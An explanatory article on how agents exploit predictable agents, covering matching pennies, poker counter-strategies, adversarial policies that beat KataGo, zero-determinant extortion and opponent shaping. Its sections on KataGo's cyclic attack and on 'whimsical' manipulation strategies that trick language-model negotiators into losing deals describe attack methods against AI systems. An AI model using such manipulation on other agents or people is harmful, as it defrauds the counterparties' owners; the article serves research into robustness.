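# How AI agents exploit the agents they can model, and the trust mechanisms that limit it

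## What it means to exploit an agent by modelling it

Opponent modelling means predicting how another agent will act and using that prediction to choose one's own action. An agent here is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm, a poker program, or a language model haggling over a price for its owner. Game theorists have long studied opponent modelling, mostly with human players in mind. It has become more pressing because people now delegate decisions such as pricing and bargaining to software, which is unusually easy to predict. An agent that others can predict may lose money to them, but it can't protect itself just by becoming unpredictable, because others need to predict it before they can safely cooperate with it.

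The modeller is the agent that predicts another agent's behaviour, and the modelled agent is the one it predicts. A counterparty is the agent on the other side of a deal, whichever agent is doing the predicting. The modeller exploits the modelled agent when it gains from its prediction in a way that leaves the modelled agent worse off than if the modeller had been unable to predict it.

The baseline in that last clause matters because two sales at the same price can differ in whether the seller was exploited. Suppose the owner of a used bicycle would accept anything above $40, a buyer would pay up to $100, and they settle on $50. The buyer may have had a similar bicycle on offer elsewhere for $50 and said so. The price then reflects the buyer's alternative, and it would have been the same if the buyer had known nothing about the seller's habits. Or the seller may have left the sale to a software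 agent, and the buyer had found out that this agent accepts any third offer above $40. If they would otherwise have settled on $70, the prediction cost the seller $20. In both cases the seller does better than by keeping the bicycle, but only the second involves exploitation of a prediction. A skilled bargainer's larger share is therefore weak evidence of exploitation on its own, and an experimenter also has to say what the modelled agent would have got without the prediction.

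Philosophers usually ask instead whether a deal is harmful or unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts exploitation as harmful when the victim ends up below both her starting point and what she had a right to. It adds that a deal can benefit both sides and still be exploitative, which most philosophers attribute to unfairness. By that standard, someone could object to either bicycle sale, or to neither, without knowing what the buyer had predicted.

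### Matching pennies

The clearest case is a children's game in which two players each show heads or tails on a coin. One player, the matcher, wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 to the other if they differ. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses.

Say the matcher shows heads 60% of the time and the opponent knows it. If the opponent always shows tails, it wins 1 in 60% of rounds and loses 1 in the other 40%, for an average gain of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a round. If it always shows heads, it loses an average of 0.2 a round. Tails is therefore the opponent's best response, the action with the highest average payoff for an agent given what the other agent does. More generally, a matcher that shows heads with probability *p* loses an average of |2*p* − 1| a round to an opponent that knows *p* and plays its best response. That is 0.4 if the matcher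 shows heads 70% of the time and 1 if it always does. The loss is zero only at 50%, where heads and tails give the opponent the same average payoff, so knowing the frequency doesn't help it.

When both players mix 50/50, neither can gain by changing its own strategy alone. This makes the pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium, the only one in matching pennies. The 50/50 mix also gives each player its security level, the highest expected payoff it can guarantee whatever the other does, which here is 0. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, suggest picturing an agent that must choose its probabilities first and show them to the other agent, but not which side of the coin it will play next. Such a binding, visible choice is called a commitment. If the other agent responds optimally, the matcher loses an average of 0.2 a round by committing to 60/40 and nothing by committing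 to 50/50.

The same protection exists in every finite two-player zero-sum game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each player's equilibrium payoff in these games equals its security level. The opponent's gain is always the player's loss, so the opponent that exploits the player most also does the most damage, and an equilibrium strategy already allows for that opponent. Researchers who build game-playing programs therefore use the equilibrium payoff as their baseline. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on adapting to opponents in games with hidden information, defines a strategy's exploitability as the extra payoff, relative to equilibrium, that an opponent can get by countering it optimally. For the 60/40 matcher, this baseline agrees with the one above, because the equilibrium payoff is 0 and the matcher would also have averaged 0 against an uninformed opponent that flips a fair coin.

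Exploiting another player is risky because it can make the exploiter predictable. If the matcher notices that the opponent always shows tails and switches to tails too, the opponent loses 1 a round instead of gaining 0.2. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) points out that a player may set this up on purpose, by playing very cautiously at first and turning aggressive once the other side has adapted. Small errors in estimating the matcher's frequency matter less. If the true frequency of heads is 55%, always showing tails still earns 0.1. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes the aim of safe exploitation as profiting from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game. This isn't possible in a single round of matching pennies, since any departure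 from 50/50 gives up the guarantee.

Language models can also work out the safe strategy but fail to play it. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six current models on a version of the game in which one of the matcher's prizes grows to as much as eight times the base amount. The matcher's equilibrium mix stays at 50/50, because it has to keep the opponent indifferent and the opponent's prizes haven't changed. When the prize was at its largest and the models reasoned before answering, they chose the action that could win it in 95 to 99.7% of replies. In many of the replies Foster read, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly and then chose one action anyway. One model wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports the same gap between working out the right mix and playing it.

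Foster then offered the models a random-number tool. When the prompt prescribed the probabilities, all six used the tool and came close to them. When the models chose their own strategy in the game, some stopped using it. Google's Gemma 4 drew a number in 98% of decisions when the prizes were symmetric, but in only 7% when they weren't. An opponent that knew the models' habits could still earn roughly 4 to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six. Against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. Foster calculated these gains by picking the opponent's best reply using half of the recorded choices and scoring it on the other half, so they show how much an opponent could gain, but not whether a live adversary would learn to do it.

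### Games with something to share

Most dealings between agents are not zero-sum. A sale, a loan or a joint project can leave both sides better off, and the advice to play the equilibrium is weaker in such cases. One reason, given by Ganzfried and Sun, is that a game may have several equilibria, and an agent that follows one has no guarantee if the counterparty follows another. For example, two drivers approaching each other on a road without traffic rules might each get 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Both conventions are equilibria, but a driver who keeps left gets 0 against one who keeps right.

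Equilibrium play can also be safe and poor. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs (the row agent's first):

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent scores higher by defecting whatever the other agent does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and 1 is each agent's security level, so no modeller can push a steady defector below it. But two steady defectors get 1 each when they could have had 3. Shoham and Leyton-Brown locate the dilemma here, since mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes that both agents could improve on together. Taking turns at defecting averages 2.5 each, which is also less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. If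 the same agents meet repeatedly, each can base its next move on the other's last one, and then it matters a good deal who can predict whom.

The ultimatum game creates the same tension in bargaining. A sender proposes how to split a sum of money with a receiver. If the receiver accepts, they split it as proposed, and if it rejects, both get nothing. In the iterated version, they play many rounds.

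Suppose the sum is 10, in whole units, and the receiver will accept anything above zero because refusing leaves it with nothing. A sender that knows this offers 1. A sender that didn't know might have offered 4 to be safe, in which case the prediction leaves the receiver 3 worse off. Now suppose the receiver has bound itself to refuse anything below 4. A sender that knows this offers 4, and both gain from the prediction, because a sender that didn't know might have offered 2 and left both with nothing.

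Whether being predictable hurts an agent depends on the game and on what there is to predict. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other, running a copy of it to learn what it will do. In zero-sum games, only the simulator benefits. The paper also constructs a game in which only the simulated player benefits, and others in which the option to simulate hurts both players.

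### What a modeller can know, and how it finds out

The 60/40 matcher had a fixed policy, a rule for acting that stays the same from round to round, and its only weakness was that it showed one side more often than the other. Agents that learn have no such constant frequency, but the way they learn can be just as predictable. For example, a matcher might count how often its opponent has shown each side and show whichever is ahead, with heads on a tie. This is a simple form of fictitious play, a learning rule in which an agent best-responds to the other side's past frequencies. An opponent that knows the rule can keep the same tally, predict the matcher's next move, and show the opposite. It plays tails, heads, tails, heads, and the matcher's tally stays close to even, as it would against a fair coin. The opponent wins every round, which makes this matcher five times as exploitable as the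 60/40 one.

A modeller can also exploit another agent by manipulating its beliefs. In the iterated ultimatum game, a receiver may be trying to judge from the offers what kind of sender it faces. A sender that knows how the receiver draws its conclusions can choose its early offers to mislead it. This takes more modelling depth, meaning more layers of "I think that you think" that an agent can represent. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) explains that in the standard models of such reasoning, an agent can represent only agents shallower than itself, so it cannot correctly infer the intentions of a deeper one.

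How much of this a modeller can find out depends on its access. If it can only watch the agent, it learns slowly. A fair coin gives between 40 and 60 heads in 100 tosses more than 95% of the time, so a modeller that has seen 60 heads in 100 rounds can't yet be confident that it has found a bias. If it can query a copy of the agent, it can run 10,000 rounds in private with nothing at stake and estimate the frequency to within about one percentage point. It can also test the copy in situations that the original hasn't met yet. Reading the code or the weights (the learned numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour) can reveal the rule itself. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that a language model's weights are only part of the program, because the model's output also depends on the initial prompt and the sampling settings.

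A modeller with deep enough access to an agent can exploit it even when the agent randomises its moves optimally. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. Knowing these probabilities gives a modeller no advantage, but a modeller that can predict the robot's random-number generator knows the next move and wins every time. Likewise, playing 50/50 in matching pennies protects a player only while the opponent cannot predict each random choice.

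People are predictable too. In the 2001 experiment on which Foster based the game with the enlarged prize, 96% of the human subjects went for that prize. But nobody can reset a person and try again. A buyer who tries a low opening bid on a human seller sees one reaction, and the seller remembers it. With a copy of the seller's software agent, the buyer could try a thousand opening bids, wipe the copy's memory after each, and use only the best one in the real sale. Kovarik and colleagues add that if the test looks enough like the agent's usual surroundings, the agent may be unable to tell whether it is in the test or the real sale. Many owners also use the same underlying model, and Foster argues that experience against one of its instances could help an opponent against others with similar prompts and settings. *An Economy of AI Agents*, a 2025 survey, adds that software agents, unlike human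 players, may be able to make their play depend on each other's source code.

In matching pennies, it is sensible to randomise and keep the coin hidden. On the road without traffic rules, two drivers who each flip a coin to choose a side will conflict half the time, whereas others can safely meet a driver they all know keeps left. Secrecy does more harm when one side must risk something first. In the trust game that Kovařík and colleagues analyse, a saver who cannot check an investment agent keeps her money in the bank, and both lose the profit they could have shared. A partner cannot safely rely on an agent it cannot predict, but the access it would need to predict the agent is also what a modeller needs to exploit it.

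## Exploiting a fixed agent: poker, Go and market agents

A modeller can study an agent with a fixed policy for as long as it needs, and an exploit that works once is likely to work again. Researchers first studied such exploits with poker programs, then with a Go program far stronger than any human, and recently with language models that buy and sell.

### Poker: how far to trust an estimate

Poker researchers have studied how to exploit an opponent by modelling it. An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability, but *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) points out that it forfeits what a best response would win from an opponent with fixed weaknesses. The natural alternative is to record the opponent's play, estimate its strategy and play the best response to that estimate. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes a 2007 poker test in which each such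 counter-strategy did very well against the opponent it targeted but poorly against others.

Rock, paper, scissors shows the risk of relying on an estimate of how an opponent plays. Suppose a win scores 1 point, a loss scores −1, and a player estimates that its opponent shows rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If the estimate is right, always showing paper scores an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round. But if the opponent always shows scissors, the player loses 1 point a round.

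Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a compromise called the restricted Nash response. The player supposes that the opponent follows the estimate with probability *p* and otherwise plays its best response to the player. If *e* is the estimated strategy, the player looks for a strategy *s* of its own, and a strategy *r* for the free opponent, that satisfy this condition:

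*s* is a best response to *p* · *e* + (1 − *p*) · *r*, and *r* is a best response to *s*.

With *p* = 0, *s* is a Nash equilibrium strategy, and with *p* = 1 it is a best response to the estimate. For values in between, *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes how to find *s* by solving an enlarged game that opens with a random draw only the opponent sees. With probability *p*, the opponent must play according to the estimate. Otherwise, it chooses its moves freely. An ordinary equilibrium of this enlarged game contains *s*.

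For the rock-heavy opponent above, the restricted Nash responses come out as follows:

| *p* | Player's strategy | Average gain if the estimate is right | Average loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | One third each | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The mix of rock and paper keeps two thirds of the gain from always playing paper, with one third of the risk, because rock beats the scissors that would punish paper. Playing paper with probability two thirds and the safe strategy otherwise also earns 0.17, but it can lose 0.67. The trade can be even better in larger games. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) reports that for some values of *p*, the method makes a player much less exploitable while giving up only a little of what it wins from its target.

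The player still needs a decent estimate of how the opponent plays. According to the 2017 survey, the method requires many observations and can overfit, fitting chance patterns in the recorded hands rather than the opponent's habits. Later versions apply the restriction separately at each decision point. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* uses this form and updates its counts of the opponent's actions after every hand.

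Ganzfried and Sandholm set a stricter condition, safe exploitation, which requires that the player still be guaranteed the value of the game. According to Jeary and Turrini, Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms keep a running total of the "gifts" the player has received. A gift is a mistake that loses the opponent money even against safe play. If the gifts so far are worth 3 chips, the player can use a strategy whose worst case is 3 chips below the value of the game. Rock, paper, scissors has no gifts, because playing each move one-third of the time earns 0 on average against every opponent, so under this rule the player could never start exploiting.

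These methods work only in games where a computer can find an equilibrium, or something close to one. Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, too many for anyone to calculate how exploitable a Go program is, so an attacker can only look for a strategy that beats it.

### KataGo: searching with the victim's own network

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The program improves on these estimates by searching ahead, and the number of visits measures how much it searches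 before a move.

The attackers could show KataGo's network any position and read its output, but they couldn't see its weights. They trained an adversary program, which started out playing at random, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves in these games because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

When KataGo searches, it uses its own network to guess the other side's replies, which makes sense for a program that trains against itself. The adversary used KataGo's network for this instead. Its search worked like this:

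1. From the current position, the adversary picks a candidate move, guided by its own network and by the lines of play it has already examined.
2. It gives the resulting position to KataGo's network and draws KataGo's reply from the probabilities that come back.
3. It repeats these two steps until it reaches a position it hasn't examined before, and estimates who will win from there.
4. It uses that estimate to update its view of the moves that led there, and starts another line. After 600 visits it plays the move that the search favours.

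This is almost literally opponent modelling, but the model is imperfect because it predicts the move KataGo would make if it didn't search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that reproduces KataGo's full search at every reply, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's search budget.

An adversary that starts out playing randomly never beats KataGo, so it learns little about what works. The attackers therefore trained it first against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to stronger versions as its win rate rose. They then gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

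In the first exploit, the adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

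A new adversary trained against this patched version found the cyclic attack. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures the group. KataGo's network usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture.

The cyclic adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. Against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits a move, which Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best human players, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million visits a move, which takes more than an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

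Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by reaching a kind of position that KataGo misjudges, which doesn't require the general strength needed to beat many opponents. An amateur who sees that the ring is in danger can save it, which leaves the adversary in a bad position. Searching beyond 600 visits didn't help the adversary, which suggests that it wasn't winning by reading further ahead. Attacks that beat KataGo's final network also transferred poorly to a much earlier one.

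Other programs nevertheless shared the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both also superhuman. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would be virtually certain to win.

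### Patching KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary did steadily worse, and by May 2023 it won none of 50 games in one test against the newest network. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. It won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings of stones.

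Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. They attacked later KataGo networks, which had trained on more than twice as many of these positions. They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat KataGo. Finally, they built a Go program on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional neural network, the type KataGo uses. They did this because KataGo's developer suspected that convolutional networks learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups.

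| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits a move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, to December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
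| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The other attacks in the table are variants of the original, with a different size of ring or different stones inside it. People find them all about equally easy to answer, but KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on without learning a general defense.

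The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the separately trained adversary had little success against a KataGo that searched 4,096 positions, though it had been trained with less than 5% of the defender's training compute. But every defence lost to at least one attacker that trained after the defence was in place. The vision transformer also lost, so the convolutional design is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program meets only an opponent that reasons exactly as it does and may never explore the positions that both misjudge. They found that defending against any single fixed attack took little compute, and think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully.

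### Whimsical strategies in a coffee market

A negotiator can send any message, and so has far more options than a Go player, who has at most a few hundred moves to choose from. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) looked for weaknesses in language-model negotiators by generating many strategies and testing them. When they asked a language model directly for manipulative tactics, it produced textbook ones such as anchoring, in which a negotiator opens with an extreme figure to pull the price towards it. The targeted models mostly resisted these tactics.

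They then gave the model a Wikipedia article and a description of the market, and had it turn the article into negotiating strategies. They did this with 2,500 articles, on subjects from game theory to Soviet history, and got about 12 strategies from each, or 30,000 in all. In a strategy based on an article about neural networks, the buyer claims that a mathematical fault stops its wallet from paying more than $3. In another, the buyer treats coffee beans as hostages and negotiates their release.

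The test market had one buyer and one seller. The seller had ten coffee beans, each worth $4 to it, and the buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8. Any price between $4 and $8 a bean left both better off. They had five turns to make offers, accept or walk away. The researchers counted a loss whenever an agent accepted a deal worse than walking away, which for the seller meant a price below $4 a bean, such as $20 for all ten.

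When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played both sides for 1,000 rounds without special strategies, every deal left both sides better off. The researchers then gave the GPT-5.1 buyer the generated strategies and tested it against three sellers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash took a loss in 0.2% of interactions, GPT-5.1 in 0.5%, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. Qwen3-4B sometimes lost nearly everything it had.

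These rates leave out much of what counts as exploitation here. A seller that would have got $6 and was talked down to $4.10 is worse off because of the buyer's strategy, but it hasn't made a loss. The rates also average over a large pool of strategies, most of which are presumably useless. A real attacker could test the pool on a copy of the seller and keep only what worked. Huang and colleagues don't report how often a successful strategy succeeds again, so such an attacker could do much more damage than the 0.5% rate indicates, or no more if the successes were mostly luck.

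Unlike the adversary in Go, the buyer had no prediction of the seller's next move and could learn about a particular seller only by seeing which strategies worked on it. Huang and colleagues hypothesize that the strategies worked because developers train models to resist the manipulation that people fall for, and few people would believe in a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that caps the price of beans. Training data would therefore contain few examples of anyone refusing such a claim, so a helpful model goes along with it. The loss rates alone can't confirm this explanation.

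### Can prompts or training protect a negotiator?

Huang and colleagues did not test any defences. They doubt that rules in a system prompt would be enough, because whoever writes the rules has to imagine the attack first. Microsoft Research's follow-up benchmark, *SocialReasoning-Bench*, provides some evidence on prompting. It scores agents from 0 to 1 on how much of the available gain they secure for their users when haggling over a price or arranging a meeting. An instruction to consult every source and push for the user's best outcome raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 in haggling and 0.21 in scheduling, but barely changed the older GPT-4.1's. Even so, every model ended up at or near zero in haggling.

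The benchmark also includes hostile counterparties, and Microsoft's documentation page *Generating data* lists both scripted attacks and whimsical ones drawn from Wikipedia. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did substantially worse at scheduling against these counterparties. Their haggling scores barely changed because they had already been giving almost everything away to ordinary sellers. Microsoft Research gives no separate result for the defensive prompt against whimsical attacks.

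Training helps against a manipulation that developers can identify. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter buyer against a seller that begs. Training reduced the share of cases in which the buyer exceeded its price limit from 7.81% to 0.20%. However, begging is a familiar tactic, and GPT-5.4 exceeded the limit in only 0.39% of cases even without reasoning first. The result is more like KataGo beating the original cyclic adversary than KataGo facing a new one.

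Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* that ordinary assistants are exploitable because they are agreeable. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on six kinds of negotiation and scheduling, and it scored 0.627 on average, against 0.613 for the far larger GPT-5.2. But the scenarios were ordinary ones, so the average is weak evidence of how the model would fare against an opponent that had searched for its weaknesses.

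### Average strength and the worst opponent

KataGo had an excellent average record, and GPT-5.1 made no losing deals against an ordinary buyer, but an opponent that searched for their errors could still exploit both. Self-play made KataGo stronger against programs like itself, but those programs never built the rings that it misjudged. A poker counter-strategy has the same problem, since it can beat its target by a wide margin and still lose heavily to another opponent.

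Stronger agents were harder to attack. KataGo lost less often when it searched more, and GPT-5.1 lost money far less often than Qwen3-4B. Comparing GPT-5.1's 0.5% with KataGo's 97.3% doesn't show that language models are much safer, because the Go attackers trained an adversary against one program for the equivalent of more than 2,000 days on one graphics processor, while the whimsical strategies came from a general pool that nobody had tuned to a particular seller.

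In Go, the defender was also frozen while the attacker trained. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the defender during the attack, so that an exploit stops working soon after an opponent finds it. The attacker would then have to predict how the defender learns.

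## Exploiting an agent that learns: extortion and opponent shaping

An opponent can also exploit an agent that keeps learning, by influencing what it learns. Most learning agents do more of whatever has earned them high rewards. An opponent that knows this can respond so that each improvement the learner makes benefits the opponent even more. Researchers first worked out this strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then built programs that discover such strategies on their own. In 2025, researchers trained one language model to exploit another this way.

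### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The best-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It became famous through Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Over a long game, it ensures that both players get the same average score. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that tit-for-tat belongs to a larger family of strategies, many of them far less fair.

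Press and Dyson studied memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating: *p*<sub>cc</sub> after both players cooperated, *p*<sub>cd</sub> after the player cooperated and the opponent defected, *p*<sub>dc</sub> after the reverse, and *p*<sub>dd</sub> after both defected. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0). A longer memory gives an opponent no advantage, because Press and Dyson proved that some shorter-memory strategy would have produced the same scores.

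Let *v*<sub>cc</sub>, *v*<sub>cd</sub>, *v*<sub>dc</sub> and *v*<sub>dd</sub> be the shares of rounds that end in each outcome over a long game. The player cooperates in a share *v*<sub>cc</sub> + *v*<sub>cd</sub> of rounds. Her probabilities give the same share in another form, *p*<sub>cc</sub>*v*<sub>cc</sub> + *p*<sub>cd</sub>*v*<sub>cd</sub> + *p*<sub>dc</sub>*v*<sub>dc</sub> + *p*<sub>dd</sub>*v*<sub>dd</sub>. Subtracting one from the other gives:

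(*p*<sub>cc</sub> − 1)*v*<sub>cc</sub> + (*p*<sub>cd</sub> − 1)*v*<sub>cd</sub> + *p*<sub>dc</sub>*v*<sub>dc</sub> + *p*<sub>dd</sub>*v*<sub>dd</sub> = 0

The equation holds whatever the opponent does, although the opponent's choices change the shares. Each player's average score is also a weighted sum of the same four shares, with the payoffs as weights. So if the player chooses probabilities that make the four coefficients match a combination of the two players' payoffs, the equation becomes a linear relation between their scores. Press and Dyson derived this relation by setting a determinant to zero, and named the strategies zero-determinant strategies.

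Suppose the player wants her gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 to be three times the opponent's. She needs (her score − 1) − 3 × (opponent's score − 1) to equal zero on average. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), the calculation goes as follows:

| Last round (player, opponent) | Payoffs | (Player's − 1) − 3 × (opponent's − 1) | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
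| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Cooperated, defected | 0, 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Defected, cooperated | 5, 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by 26 turns the numbers into valid probabilities, and any divisor from 13 upwards would enforce the same relation.

If the opponent always cooperates, the equation reduces to 4*v*<sub>cc</sub> = 7*v*<sub>dc</sub>, so the extortioner cooperates in 7 out of 11 rounds. She averages 41/11 points (about 3.73) and the opponent averages 21/11 (about 1.91). If the opponent always defects, both average 1. Any extra point the opponent earns brings the extortioner three, so the opponent does best by cooperating every time. Whether the opponent has been exploited depends on the baseline, since 1.91 is more than the 1 from mutual defection but well below the 3 from mutual cooperation.

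With a factor of 5 instead of 3, the extortioner gets at best 3.94 and the opponent 1.59. As the factor rises further, the opponent's reward for cooperating shrinks towards zero. Tit-for-tat has a factor of 1. Other zero-determinant strategies fix the opponent's score at any chosen value from 1 to 3. For example, a player who uses the probabilities (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4) leaves the opponent with an average of 2 whatever it does.

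### Giving in and refusing

Press and Dyson then identified one kind of opponent that gives in to extortion. This opponent, which they call evolutionary, adjusts its strategy to raise its own score and doesn't consider that the other player might change hers. They simulated it against an extortioner with a factor of 5, changing its strategy in small steps that each improved its score. It ended up cooperating fully in every run, although they had no proof that this always happens. The extortioner only has to know that the opponent follows its own score. She can then leave her strategy running without predicting any of the opponent's moves.

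An opponent with a theory of mind assumes the extortioner might change her strategy in response to its own play. It can refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms, which turns the game into an ultimatum game. If it refuses an extortion factor of 3, it loses 0.91 points a round and she loses 2.73, so she has good reason to back down. But if she has fixed her strategy and stopped paying attention, the opponent only hurts itself by refusing, unless others knew beforehand that it was bound to reject unfair terms.

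### People against extortionate programs

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested this on 60 students. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four programs, without being told that the opponent was a computer. Two programs were extortionate, and the stronger one enforced Press and Dyson's factor of 3. The other two were generous, meaning they rewarded cooperation just as steeply but were not designed to outscore the human.

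The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents but earned less than the generous ones:

| Program | Its average earnings per round |
|---|---|
| Strong extortion | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | €0.237 |

A fully cooperative human would have earned the strong extortioner about €0.37. But people cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs, compared with 67.7% against the generous ones. By the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion had stopped cooperating. A human who cooperated 10% less with the strong extortioner lost 1.1 cents a round, while the program lost 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that slow learning alone doesn't explain the difference in cooperation, because the generous programs were equally complex and offered similar incentives. More than half of the students said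 afterwards that equality had affected their decisions.

People resist extortion less when they have no one to teach a lesson. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, the subjects knew they were playing a computer and had longer to learn. They came to cooperate about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and by the end more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the payoff from mutual cooperation.

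Refusal also protects less when the extortioner can replace a partner who refuses. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, where stronger players had this option, those who extorted averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1. Stronger players who did not extort averaged 22.1 cents, as did their partners. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try extortion unprompted. Extortion worked only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium, and in the others cooperation broke down.

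Extortion also does poorly when it spreads through a population. If two extortioners each demand three times the other's gain, both demands can be met only when each gets 1, the payoff from mutual defection. As extortioners become more common, they meet each other more often, and more cooperative strategies can take over. However, according to *The Art of War*, Adami and Hintze found that zero-determinant strategies can be effective if players can identify their opponents and adjust to them. Hilbe and colleagues add that an extortioner can succeed by sticking to its strategy or by adapting more slowly than its partners, which puts the faster learners at a disadvantage.

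### LOLA: looking one learning step ahead

Press and Dyson derived their strategies with algebra. Machine-learning researchers wanted agents that could find such strategies themselves, and called the approach opponent shaping. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of the first methods, LOLA.

Suppose agent 1's strategy depends on a set of numbers θ₁ and agent 2's on θ₂, and that their expected payoffs are *V*₁ and *V*₂. A naive learner repeatedly changes its own numbers in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest:

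θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁*V*₁

Here ∇₁ is the derivative with respect to θ₁, and δ sets the size of the step. The naive learner treats agent 2 as if it were fixed. A LOLA agent instead expects agent 2 to take a naive step of its own, Δθ₂ = η ∇₂*V*₂, and tries to maximise its payoff after that step, *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For a small step, this is approximately *V*₁ + (Δθ₂)<sup>T</sup> ∇₂*V*₁. Agent 2's step depends on what agent 1 is doing, so LOLA differentiates through it, and the update gains a second term:

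θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁*V*₁ + δη (∇₂*V*₁)<sup>T</sup> ∇₁∇₂*V*₂

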